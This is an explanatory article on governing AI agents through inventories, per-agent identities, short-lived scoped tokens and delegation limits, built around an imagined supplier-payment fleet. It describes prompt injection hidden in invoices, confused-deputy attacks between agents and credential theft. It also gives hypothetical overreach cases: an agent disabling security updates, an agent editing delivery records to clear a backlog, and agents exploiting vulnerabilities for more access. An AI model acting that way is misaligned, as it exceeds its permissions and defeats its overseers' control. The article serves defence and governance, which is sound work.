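# Governing autonomous AI agents: inventories, temporary credentials, permission tiers and human approval

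## What gives an AI agent its authority, and how that goes wrong

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write and deploy code, watch for security problems and handle purchasing. Governing an agent means deciding what it may do with the organisation's data, money and systems, and keeping a person answerable for the result. Many of the methods come from identity and access management, the branch of computer security that controls which people and programs can reach which systems. An agent has no authority until someone gives it a credential, such as a password or a digital key, which leads other systems to act on its requests.

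### From a proposed action to an executed one

The model inside an agent produces only text. It "never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models. In the process the document describes, a developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The program runs the tool, which might query a database or write a file, and returns the result to the model. The model then either requests another tool or gives its final answer.

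Each of these requests is a tool call. Some tool calls only read information. Others are write actions, which change something outside the agent by creating, editing, deleting, sending, spending or deploying. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, makes much the same distinction between retrieval tools and execution tools.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets agents find and call outside tools and data sources. A sample call published by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) is only a few lines long and names a tool, "search", and one input, "otters". Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits.

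Because a program has to carry out each call, an organisation can place a check between the proposal and the execution. The check has to be placed where the call runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished before the customer's program receives a reply.

To get a supplier paid, the program running the tool must send a request to a service such as the company's accounting system. The service accepts the request because it comes with a valid credential. An ordinary credential doesn't show which invoice the model had read or whose instruction it was following.

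### Identification, authentication and authorization

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between identification, authentication and authorization when a request reaches a service. Identification specifies which agent is making the request, such as payment agent 17 rather than agent 18 or the employee who started it. Authentication proves that the request comes from agent 17. Authorization determines what agent 17 may do once authenticated. For example, it might be allowed to read invoices but not to change a supplier's bank details.

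Under the NIST definition that the Digital Government Hub reprints, a claimant authenticates by proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or key. A thief who has copied the key can pass the same test, so passing it doesn't prove that the claimant is the key's rightful holder.

Agents mostly use types of credentials that existed before AI agents did. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and an API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as a credential that anyone who holds it can use in every way that any other holder can.

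OAuth is a standard for lending access without handing over a password. The owner of an account approves a program's request, an authorization server exchanges that approval for an access token, and the program presents the token to the service. The token has a scope, meaning the actions it permits, and a duration. Jones and Hardt's sample token lasts one hour. It is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. OAuth is MCP's main way of authorizing agents, so an agent's access is often only as narrow as the scope someone chose when issuing the token.

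### Why controls for employees and fixed programs fit agents badly

An employee's access changes slowly. A manager requests an account when the person joins, someone reviews it from time to time, and the company closes it when the person leaves. A conventional program is even easier to control, because its developer wrote the steps in advance. A reviewer can read the code, list the services it calls and grant access only to those.

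That method fails when the program chooses its own steps. An agent can decide its sequence of actions while it runs, depending on the task and on what it reads, which Kim and colleagues count among the main differences between agents and traditional software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that even identical prompts can lead to different actions. The reviewer therefore has no complete list of calls to work from, which makes it hard to apply least privilege, the rule that an identity holds only the access its present task needs. Booth and colleagues put this problem to the public as an open question.

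An agent with permissions it shouldn't have can do more damage because it works quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. A clerk who misunderstands an instruction may repeat the mistake a few times before a colleague notices, but an agent can repeat it hundreds of times before anyone checks the log.

Some agents create sub-agents to handle part of a task, and these may finish within minutes. A quarterly access review will never find such a sub-agent running, though its credential may still work. A related mistake is to check permissions only when the system starts and then reuse the stored result. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support system. The agent keeps using its earlier permissions, which lets the attacker into account-management functions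 that should have required a new check for every request.

Security specialists disagree with some of their readers about how much of this is new. In *Back to the Future*, a 2026 NIST post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that most of the problems are decades old and that existing identity standards are the right foundation. A commenter objected that permissions limit what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. Both points seem right. A payment agent needs permission to pay, and the same permission lets it pay a genuine supplier or a fraudster. Existing access controls can still keep the agent out of the payroll system, which is very useful, but some further check is needed to choose the right payee.

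### A fleet of supplier-payment agents

A worked example makes the scale easier to judge. The company in it is imaginary and the figures are invented for illustration.

The company pays its suppliers through 50 agents. Each agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares them with purchase orders and delivery records, updates the accounting system and schedules payments. Each agent makes 400 tool calls in an eight-hour day. Of these, 360 are read-only and 40 are write actions, including 2 that change a supplier's bank details.

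| | Per agent per day | Whole fleet per day | Average interval across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 400 | 20,000 | 1.4 seconds |
| Write actions | 40 | 2,000 | 14 seconds |
| Changes to bank details | 2 | 100 | 4.8 minutes |

The bank-detail changes are only 0.5% of the calls, but they carry much of the risk. A mistaken payment loses the value of one invoice, whereas a wrong account number diverts every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices, and each of those payments will look routine.

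### Four ways the authority goes wrong

The simplest failure is theft of a credential. Agents prove their identity to services, and to one another, with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate says these are easy to steal when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Someone with a copy of an agent's key could send requests directly to the accounting system without using the agent, and the log would attribute those requests to the agent.

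In a prompt injection attack, an attacker misdirects an agent without stealing its credential, by hiding instructions in content the agent reads. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the account number on file. If the model follows it, the request comes from the real agent with a valid credential, so authentication succeeds.

In security, a "confused deputy" is a trusted program that an outsider manipulates into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case close to the payment fleet. An organisation grants a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. This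 triggers no alert, and the audit log looks legitimate. Real incidents have also occurred, though not all of them involve money. Kim and colleagues cite attackers who used prompt injection to reach private code repositories on GitHub.

The same survey describes a separate variant in which the attacker supplies false data, such as a value for a financial parameter, rather than an instruction. An invoice printed with a fraudster's account number would be an example. A filter that searches for hidden commands would miss it because it contains none.

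An agent can overreach, or act beyond its assigned task, without an attacker's involvement. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they force a restart. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets or codebases, and that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or use a forgotten credential to gain more access. These are possible failures, and neither source estimates how often they occur. In the payment fleet, an agent told to clear a backlog might edit a delivery record so that a mismatched invoice goes through, and its permission to update records would cover the edit.

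An agent can also lose its owner, the named person responsible for its purpose, access and retirement. Suppose a finance manager sets up an extra payment agent for the year-end rush and then changes jobs. The agent keeps its access to the accounting system, but it is no longer anyone's job to ask why. Even with plenty of people around, responsibility can be unclear when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a payment approval that passes through planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with only part of the log, so investigators struggle to establish which agent caused an error. Ownerless agents also make the other failures more likely, because a thief, or an agent looking for a way around a restriction, can use a working key that nobody remembers.

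No single control protects against all of these failures. A credential that expires after ten minutes limits how long a thief can use it, but it doesn't stop a hidden instruction from diverting an agent whose credential is still valid. Requiring human approval for bank-detail changes could catch a diverted or overreaching agent. But if only the agent's own program enforces that approval, a thief with the credential can bypass it by contacting the accounting system directly.

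### The bad practices on NIST's list

Fisher and Galluzzo name five habits that leave organisations open to these failures. They drew on public comments on the concept paper for NIST's agent identity project and on conversations with people in the field. Their post is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it contains no counts, so it cannot show which habit is most common or does the most damage.

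When people share their personal or work logins with agents, the service can no longer tell the person from the agent. Agents can also share credentials with each other. If all 50 payment agents used one login, the accounting system would record a single identity making 20,000 calls a day, and the company could not lock out one faulty agent without stopping the other 49. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it.

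Long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get a prototype running, but they tend to end up unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. Many agents run only briefly, and NIST notes that not everyone who deploys them realises the agents' credentials should be just as temporary.

Broad scopes are harder to eliminate because newer technology does not remove them. API keys typically give access to an entire service. OAuth allows narrower grants, but an administrator can still issue a token with far more access than the task requires. A payment agent that only has to compare invoices with delivery records might receive a general "finance user" role, which also lets it edit bank details.

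The fourth habit is to run an agent on an employee's computer under that employee's account. The agent can then do whatever the employee can do, and everything it does is recorded under the employee's name. This weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that the person cannot credibly deny it. It also makes it harder to keep a central record of agents. Fisher and Galluzzo still expect local agents to persist, and suggest confining them to a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access.

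The last problem is heavy reliance on human approval. Users who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, which is called approval fatigue. NIST compares it to an attack in which criminals flood a victim with login prompts until the victim accepts one. Requiring a person to approve every write action in the payment fleet would produce 2,000 requests a day.

MCP's elicitation feature, which lets an agent ask its user for more input partway through a task, creates a different risk. An agent could use it to ask for a password, despite the protocol's warning against using it for sensitive information, and a user who typed one in would again be sharing credentials.

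## Finding and recording every agent

An organisation can only restrict an agent it knows about. An agent inventory is a maintained record of every agent and its owner, purpose, tools, credentials and status. Almost all the practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of how companies can explain what their agents do, considered such a record a precondition. They wanted it to show which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

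An inventory can also be used to control access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, in guidance quoted in Radiant Logic's *Five Eyes on Agentic AI*, advise organisations to keep a "trusted registry", compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. An unregistered agent then doesn't work, which gives teams a stronger incentive to register than a policy document does.

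### Building the inventory

1. Decide what counts as an agent. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, count a home-made script of a few dozen lines as well as a commercial coding assistant, provided it can act through tools. A chatbot that only answers questions falls outside their definition.
2. Require registration before anyone issues a credential to a new agent.
3. Search several sources for agents that already exist.
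4. Merge the results, so that an agent with a different name in each source gets one record.
5. Give every record an owner, who then completes or corrects the other fields.
6. Repeat the search on a schedule and investigate anything the inventory doesn't list.

The table shows a record for one of the supplier-payment agents. A permission tier determines whether the agent may take a class of actions without asking, must ask first, or may never take them.

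| Field | Entry for payment agent 17 | Decision the field serves |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | payments-017 | Which agent to block after a bad payment |
| Owner and successor | Head of accounts payable; her deputy | Who answers for the agent, now and after the owner leaves |
| Purpose | Match invoices with orders and schedule payments | Whether the agent needs a particular tool or permission |
| Model | Provider, name and version | Which agents to retest when a provider changes a model |
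| Host | Finance project in the company's cloud account | Where to stop the program |
| Tools | Mailbox reader, accounting system, payment scheduler | Which agents are at risk from a flaw in one tool |
| Data reached | Invoices, delivery records, supplier bank details | How serious a leak would be |
| Credentials | Names and expiry dates of two tokens | What to cancel in an emergency |
| Permission tier | Reads run; bank-detail changes wait for a person | Which calls to allow, hold or block |
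| Status and review date | Active; 15 January | Whether the agent should keep its access |

The credentials entry lists the tokens' names but not the tokens themselves, because an inventory full of working keys would be a valuable target for attackers. The scanner that Canale and Soulis built also records that a key is present on a machine but discards its value.

The tools and data fields are easy to get wrong because owners tend to describe what an agent is meant to do, while its credentials may allow much more. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, chief executive of the security company Orchid, gives the example of a staff-onboarding agent that connects to HR, payroll, ticketing and other systems, using a credential for each. He wants the inventory to include the agent's observed behaviour and its effective authority, meaning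 everything these credentials allow in combination. For agent 17, the company should therefore fill in "data reached" from the permissions on the agent's accounting login, because the design document might mention only invoices.

One thorough audit will not keep the list accurate. Canale and Soulis point out that agents leave scripts, automations and sometimes further agents behind them. In their model, an organisation retires a share δ of its unapproved tools each month. A fraction φ of those tools are agentic, and each agentic tool creates σ new ones a month. The stock grows exponentially when

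σφ > δ,

even if no more employees take up agents. The paper's illustrative figures imply a reproduction rate, σφ, of 10% a month. If the organisation retires 5% a month, the stock eventually grows by about 5% a month. Raising retirement to 15% stops the growth, but leaves ten unapproved tools per employee. The authors know of no measurement of σ, so the model identifies a threshold without showing that any organisation has crossed it.

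### Where to look for agents

Short-lived agents, agents on laptops and agents inside purchased software are the hardest to find. No single method finds all of them.

| Method | Short-lived agents | Agents on laptops | Agents inside purchased software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration at creation | Yes, if the platform that starts them also registers them | Only if the employee cooperates | Only if the buyer registers them |
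| Identity-provider and OAuth logs | Yes, if each has its own identity | No, if they borrow the employee's login | Only if they request access to company accounts |
| Network or tool gateways | Yes, if their calls pass through | Often not | Rarely, because the supplier's servers make the calls |
| Cloud and software-service consoles | Only if the console records them before they end | Rarely | Yes, if the supplier lists them |
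| Scans of employees' machines | Rarely | Yes, if the scanner recognises them | No, if they run on the supplier's servers |

Registering agents when they are created is the best way to catch those that finish before the next review or scan, which is why SC Media, a security trade publication, recommends it. Registration has to cover developers' own programs, the orchestration platforms that start agents automatically, and the visual tools business staff use to build them. A person can't fill in a form for every sub-agent, so the orchestration platform should write the record and link it to the parent agent. But an employee who runs an agent under their own login needs no new credential and may never encounter the registration step.

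An identity provider signs people and programs in to an organisation's systems. Its logs show which programs signed in, and OAuth records show who approved a program's access and with what scope. Agents are hard to pick out in these records. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. Most conventional programs have nothing to do with AI. An agent is much easier to recognise if it has its own workload identity, which a platform issues to a running program after checking where and how it runs.

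Many organisations have not set their agents up that way. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), found that 43% of organisations use shared or generic service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a human identity. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase*, found that 44% used or planned to use static API keys. A key issued directly by a service may never appear in the identity provider's logs. These percentages show that such blind spots are common among organisations, but they don't measure how many agents are affected.

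A network gateway records connections to outside services, and a tool gateway relays agents' tool calls. Either can reveal an agent that nobody registered, but Canale and Soulis describe several gaps in network discovery. A connection to a model provider doesn't show which program opened it, so an approved application and an employee's unapproved script can look identical. Laptops away from the office may bypass the gateway, and a model running on the laptop produces no outside traffic. Some gateways also depend on a catalogue. Microsoft's cloud-application discovery product recognises more than 31,000 applications but can't discover any that are missing from its catalogue.

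Trace logs, which developers keep to monitor model and tool calls, are another way to find agents. The system in *AI Trust OS* (2026) reads these logs on a schedule and checks whether each log's source is in the registry. If it isn't, the system creates a record marked "pending review" and asks an administrator to assign an owner and a risk tier. It also saves the result of every search, including those that find nothing, so an auditor can check that the searches took place. This method only finds agents whose developers have switched tracing on.

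Cloud platforms and software services have consoles that list the agents their customers build. Microsoft's Defender security portal lists agents from the company's own Copilot Studio and Foundry and from supported outside platforms, with details such as each agent's model, tools, creation time and lifecycle status. It has these details only for platforms that someone has connected.

A supplier might add an agent to an accounting package in a routine update. If the agent runs entirely on the supplier's servers and works only on data already held there, the customer may see no new sign-in, connection or program. The customer would have to learn about it from the product's settings, its release notes or a notice that the contract requires the supplier to send about new agent features. Purchasing staff therefore need to help keep the inventory.

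### What scans of employees' machines can find

Laptop scanning is the newest of these methods. Microsoft (2026) introduced a scanner for Windows devices that at first detected only one agent, OpenClaw, and planned to add others such as Claude Code. Microsoft's documentation for the preview version says each record includes the agent's name and version, the device and user, when the scanner first saw the agent, and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically. The scanner covers supported agents on enrolled devices, so it may miss a script written by an employee, which has no product name to look up.

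Canale and Soulis tried to detect home-made agents as well. Checking only for suspicious behaviour doesn't work well, because an agent and an ordinary automation script can both hold an internet connection open and run commands. Their scanner looks for a program that does both while connected to a known AI service, and combines the result with evidence from settings and installed software. They tested it on one workstation against 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were copies of the agents that contacted non-AI services instead, and two simple behavioural rules flagged all three. The scanner flagged none of the harmless workloads and detected each agent in at least three of five runs.

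That result is flattering, as the authors acknowledge. They had corrected the scanner after seeing earlier results from the same test, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. Separate tests exposed the limits:

- The scanner missed an agent that ran for five seconds and had exited before the scan.
- It missed an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux environment that runs in a virtual machine on Windows.
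- It missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.
- It caught an agent that connected intermittently in only 15 of 40 scans at random times.

The scanner normally runs once an hour, so an agent that runs for five seconds at a random moment has roughly a 1 in 720 chance of being active during a scan. Scanning more often would help, and each scan takes only about 0.15 seconds, but continuous monitoring or registering agents when they are created works better for such short-lived agents.

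### Giving every agent an owner

A discovered agent needs a named person who can say whether it should exist. SC Media argues that an agent should not simply "belong" to a department, and that each owner needs a designated successor. The advice draws on Saviynt, which sells identity software, but the reasoning is sound, because a department can't answer an urgent question about a payment and a single named owner may leave.

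Although the security or identity team runs the inventory, SC Media recommends that it share ownership of agents with the business unit. The identity team sets the standards and operates the tools, while the business unit justifies each agent's access and decides when the agent is no longer needed. Security staff can see that agent 17 has permission to edit bank details, but someone in accounts payable has to say whether the agent's work requires it.

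To find an owner for an agent nobody claims, the team can start with whoever created it, approved its OAuth grant or pays for its model use. It can also send each department a list of the agents that access that department's systems. According to Microsoft, its agent registry identifies agents whose creators have left the organisation and lets an administrator reassign them. It is better to transfer ownership as part of the leaving process, so that the successor takes over on the owner's last day.

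Deciding what to do with an agent before anyone claims it is harder. Denying it access at once follows the registry rule strictly, but suppliers go unpaid if the agent schedules real payments. Leaving it running keeps a credential in use that may be stolen or forgotten. A reasonable compromise is to refuse new credentials to unlisted agents immediately, suspend the riskiest write actions of existing ones, and set a short deadline for someone to claim them. For the payment fleet, that would mean blocking changes to bank details on the first day while letting invoice matching continue.

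### Estimating how many agents are still missing

The length of an inventory doesn't show how many agents it misses, but capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, gives an estimate. Biologists catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch a second sample. The share of the second sample that has tags indicates what share of all the fish they tagged the first time.

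Suppose the payment company has lost track of its fleet. Its security team finds 40 agents in the identity logs and 35 at a tool gateway, with 28 appearing in both. The gateway therefore picked up 28 of the 40 agents in the logs, or 70%. If it also picked up 70% of all agents, its 35 agents imply a total of

40 × 35 / 28 = 50.

The two sources together contain 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 distinct agents, so the inventory covers an estimated 94% of the total and about three agents are missing. With numbers this small, the estimated total could be off by about four in either direction by chance, though the true total can't be below the 47 already found.

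The calculation depends on the two sources being independent, meaning that an agent missing from one is no more likely to be missing from the other. In practice, the same agents are often missing from both. Suppose employees also run ten agents on laptops with local models, under their own logins and without using the gateway. None of the three counts changes, so the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 60 and the inventory covers 78% of it.

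Poor matching causes the opposite error. If four of the agents that appear in both sources have different names in each and nobody notices, the apparent overlap falls to 24 and the estimate rises to 58. Shared logins are worse, because one entry in the identity logs may represent many agents. Both searches should also cover the same period, since agents that start or stop between them distort the overlap.

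A laptop scan is a useful check because it can find agents that don't appear in the logs or at the gateway. If coverage is 94% and the scan finds eight agents, seven or eight of them should already be in the inventory. If only two are, the first two sources are missing a group of agents, and the team should treat 50 agents as a minimum.

### How many organisations can list their agents

Few organisations claim to have a complete list of their AI agents. IBM's *What is AI Agent Sprawl?* reports that 18% have a current and complete inventory, but gives neither the sample nor the question. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that found widespread use of static keys, which was backed by the identity-software company Strata, 21% kept a real-time registry. The two figures are close, but a complete inventory is not necessarily a real-time one, and IBM and Strata both sell products in this area.

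Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 82% said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. They most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%). Token Security, which sells agent-discovery software, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

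Respondents reported agents they had since discovered, although the headline is that these organisations "have" unknown agents. Those discoveries may also be compatible with the confidence that 68% had in their visibility, which the press release presents as a contradiction. An organisation has to look for unknown agents to find any, and one that finds them through a careful search may then have good reason for confidence.

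Ownership is also unclear. In the survey of 228 professionals, 15% did not know who was responsible when an agent took an unintended action. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that only 9% named their identity and access management team as the primary owner of agent access, and that the survey was sponsored by Aembit, another company that sells access controls for agents.

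Some widely quoted figures cover AI tools in general, not just agents. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) cites the vendor Reco's observation that four in five AI tools ran without IT oversight, which would include ordinary chatbots. As Canale and Soulis report, IBM's 2025 study of data breaches found that only 37% of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use. It also found that organisations with high levels of unapproved AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach.

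That cost difference is the closest these sources come to linking inventories with incidents, but the link is weak. The difference concerns unapproved AI of every kind, and organisations with a lot of it may have weak security in other ways. The Token Security survey found that 65% of respondents had an agent-related incident in the past year, but doesn't report whether those with better inventories had fewer. The rate itself is uncertain, since another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 445 professionals and conducted with the agent-security company Zenity, put it at 47%. An inventory should shorten an incident by showing responders whom to call and which credentials to cancel, but none of these surveys compares response times for listed and unlisted agents.

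## Identifying an agent and the person it acts for

An inventory lists agent 17 and its owner, but the accounting system has to establish which agent sent each call and, often, which employee that agent is working for.

Suppose Maria Ortiz, a clerk in accounts payable, asks agent 17 to record new bank details for a supplier called Northgate Paper. The agent could sign in with Ortiz's login, with a service account that all 50 payment agents share, or with its own identity.

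### Three log entries for the same change

| How agent 17 signs in | Entry in the accounting system's log | Who can be held to account |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz's login | 10:42, m.ortiz, changed bank details, Northgate Paper | Ortiz, even if she never saw the change |
| Shared service account | 10:42, svc-payments, changed bank details, Northgate Paper | The account's owner, with no link to one agent or one request |
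| Its own identity, on Ortiz's behalf | 10:42, payments-017 for m.ortiz, changed bank details, Northgate Paper | Ortiz for the request, and agent 17's owner for how the agent is set up |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, calls it impersonation to let an agent use a person's login. If the new account turns out to belong to a fraudster, neither Ortiz nor the company can show whether she or the agent made the change. One advantage of the arrangement is that the agent can never do more than Ortiz could do herself.

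When 50 agents share a service account, that account needs enough permissions for all their jobs. A clerk who isn't allowed to edit bank details might therefore get the edit made by asking an agent.

If agent 17 has its own identity, anyone reading the log can tell its actions from those of Ortiz and the other 49 agents. But that identity supplies only the "payments-017" part of the entry. The words "for m.ortiz" depend on delegation, in which a person or agent gives another agent limited authority, with a record of who granted it. When work has no requester, such as an overnight run that matches invoices, the log should name only the agent, and the agent's owner is responsible for the run.

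This arrangement can fail when an agent controls a web browser. If agent 17 uses the accounting website in a session that Ortiz opened, the log records her name even if the agent has its own identity. South describes an early proposal called Web Bot Auth, in which agents sign their web requests. A website can use the signature to identify the agent platform that sent the traffic, but the signature doesn't grant permission to do anything in a particular account.

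### Proving which program is running

A workload identity depends on checks of the program and its host, so agent 17 needs no stored password. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard format for these identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIRE consists of a central server and a small helper program on each host. (Its documentation calls the helper an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI.)

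1. An administrator registers agent 17 on the server under a name such as `spiffe://company.example/payments/017`, and lists the conditions a program must meet to receive that name.
2. The server verifies the host. When the helper starts, it sends evidence of which machine it is running on, such as a document signed by the cloud provider. The server checks this and gives the helper an identity of its own.
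3. The helper verifies the process. Agent 17's program requests its identity over a connection that works only inside the host, without sending a password. The helper looks up facts about the program through the operating system, such as its user account and a digital fingerprint of its file, and compares them with the registered conditions.
4. If they match, the program receives a short-lived identity document, signed by the server, and a matching private key.
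5. The helper renews the document before it expires, which by default is after an hour, unless an administrator has removed the registration.

When agent 17 connects to the accounting system, it presents the document and proves that it holds the private key without revealing it. The accounting system can identify itself in the same way, which keeps the agent from sending bank details to an impostor.

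The registered conditions determine how well the company can tell its agents apart. If all 50 agents run the same program under the same user account, they meet the same conditions and receive the same identity, which is little better than a shared login. Each agent needs something of its own that the helper can check, such as a separate user account. Sub-agents that run inside agent 17's process are harder to separate, because the operating system reports a single process.

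These checks prove that a particular program is running on a particular host. An agent diverted by prompt injection still passes all of them, so they don't prove that the model's decision is sound.

They also don't always establish which model is making the decisions. Many agents call a model on a provider's servers, and the provider can replace that model without changing the agent's program file. South argues that an agent's identity should include its model, version and capabilities, so that services can consider them when granting access. The accounting system could then refuse a model version that the company hadn't tested. But attackers can also mislead a tested model, so the extra details don't make any single decision trustworthy.

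### Recording the user and the agent in one token

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a program trade one token for another with different limits. Agent 17 sends the company's authorization server a token that represents Ortiz and a token that represents itself. It also states which service it wants to call and what it wants to do there. The server verifies both tokens, checks whether company policy allows agent 17 to act for Ortiz, and issues a new token with contents like these:

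```json
{
  "sub": "m.ortiz",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/payments/017" },
  "aud": "https://accounting.company.example",
  "scope": "supplier.bank.update",
  "exp": 1791370020
}
```

The outer "sub" field identifies the user, and "act" identifies the acting agent. The "aud" (audience) field identifies the only service that should accept the token, so the payroll system would reject a stolen copy. The scope is the permitted action, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The authorization server signs the token so the accounting system can detect any alteration.

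The "act" field is optional in the standard. A server that leaves it out issues a token containing only Ortiz's name, so the agent is again impersonating Ortiz. The accounting system also has to write both names to its log. The company can test this simply by having an agent make a harmless change and then reading the log entry.

Older systems may not accept such tokens. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them to check the detailed token and then send the API key the old system expects. The old system's log will then show only the key's account, so the gateway has to record the agent and the person behind each call.

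The scope in the example doesn't specify a supplier, so it would permit a change to any supplier's account. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions and could limit the token to Northgate's record.

OAuth also assumes that a program acts for one person at a time. South gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the CFO can, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. A safe agent would use only the permissions that everyone in the chat shares, but South found no widely used protocol that supports this.

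### Shrinking authority along a chain

Northgate sent its new bank details in a letter. Agent 17 passes the letter to a sub-agent, which extracts the account number. The sub-agent needs far less access than agent 17, and agent 17 needs far less than Ortiz.

| | Actions allowed | Records covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz | Read and edit supplier records, schedule payments, approve expenses | All suppliers |
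| Agent 17 | Read the letter, update bank details | Northgate Paper |
| Sub-agent | Read the letter | The one letter |

If P stands for a set of permissions, the rule is

P(sub-agent) ⊆ P(agent 17) ⊆ P(Ortiz).

Each set of permissions must fit inside the one before it. These limits have to be part of the credentials, because a hijacked agent could ignore an instruction to respect them.

South describes two ways for an agent to narrow a token when it delegates. In the first, agent 17 asks the authorization server for a narrower token each time. This keeps policy in one place and makes access easier to withdraw, but each delegation adds a delay. In the second, the agent narrows the token itself without contacting the server, using a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits.

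Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a secret key and a piece of text. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret key K, and each new condition produces a new code:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier = Northgate")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

Agent 17 holds s₁. To delegate, it adds the "read only" condition, computes s₂ and gives the sub-agent the conditions and s₂, but not s₁. The sub-agent can add further conditions, but it can't remove "read only", because it would need s₁ to produce a valid code. The service that receives the token has K and can recompute the whole series. However, the issuer may not know which narrower tokens exist, which makes them hard to cancel.

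The mathematics prevents authority from growing, but it doesn't ensure that the original grant was small enough. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on agent permissions, describes systems that choose a token's scope by how closely each permission matches the meaning of the task. A poor match produces a valid token with too much access.

Narrow tokens also don't control what agents send each other. Agent 17 could paste the whole supplier list into the sub-agent's instructions, giving it the data without a call to the accounting system. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. If the sub-agent runs on another company's servers, sending it Northgate's letter is a disclosure that needs its own authorization.

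For the audit trail, a token can record the chain by placing one "act" field inside another. The sub-agent would appear as the current actor, with agent 17 nested inside it and Ortiz as the user. Under the token exchange standard, a service must base its access decision on the current actor and the token's main fields, and earlier actors are listed only for information. South goes much further and wants the service at the end of a chain to be able to verify every link back to the user.

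Agents in a long chain can pass on misunderstandings as well as permissions. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind warn that each agent may carry out a request that breaks no explicit rule without considering whether it still fits the original intent. They propose that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to verify them. This would help only if the model detects the ambiguity, whereas a read-only token stops a sub-agent from editing records either way.

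### When a weaker agent borrows a stronger one's authority

The confused-deputy problem also arises between agents, when an agent with few privileges gets a more privileged agent to act for it. Suppose the company has a mailbox agent that can read suppliers' emails and send messages to other agents, but can't edit the accounting system. A fraudster emails the mailbox agent a false notice of new bank details.

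1. The mailbox agent asks agent 17 to update Northgate's account number.
2. Agent 17 confirms that the request comes from the real mailbox agent.
3. Agent 17 sends the change to the accounting system with its own credential.
4. The accounting system confirms that agent 17 may edit bank details and accepts the change.

Every identity check returns the correct result, but nothing checks whether the mailbox agent had authority to request this change. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system called SAGA that separates permission to contact an agent from authorization of the requests that follow. In this case, the mailbox agent would be allowed to send agent 17 an invoice but not an instruction to edit a supplier's record.

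A more general remedy is for agent 17 to act with authority derived from whoever made the request. It would exchange the mailbox agent's token for one addressed to the accounting system, and that token could contain only permissions that both agents have. Since the mailbox agent can't edit bank details, the accounting system would refuse the change. This works only if agent 17 has no broader credential of its own to use instead.

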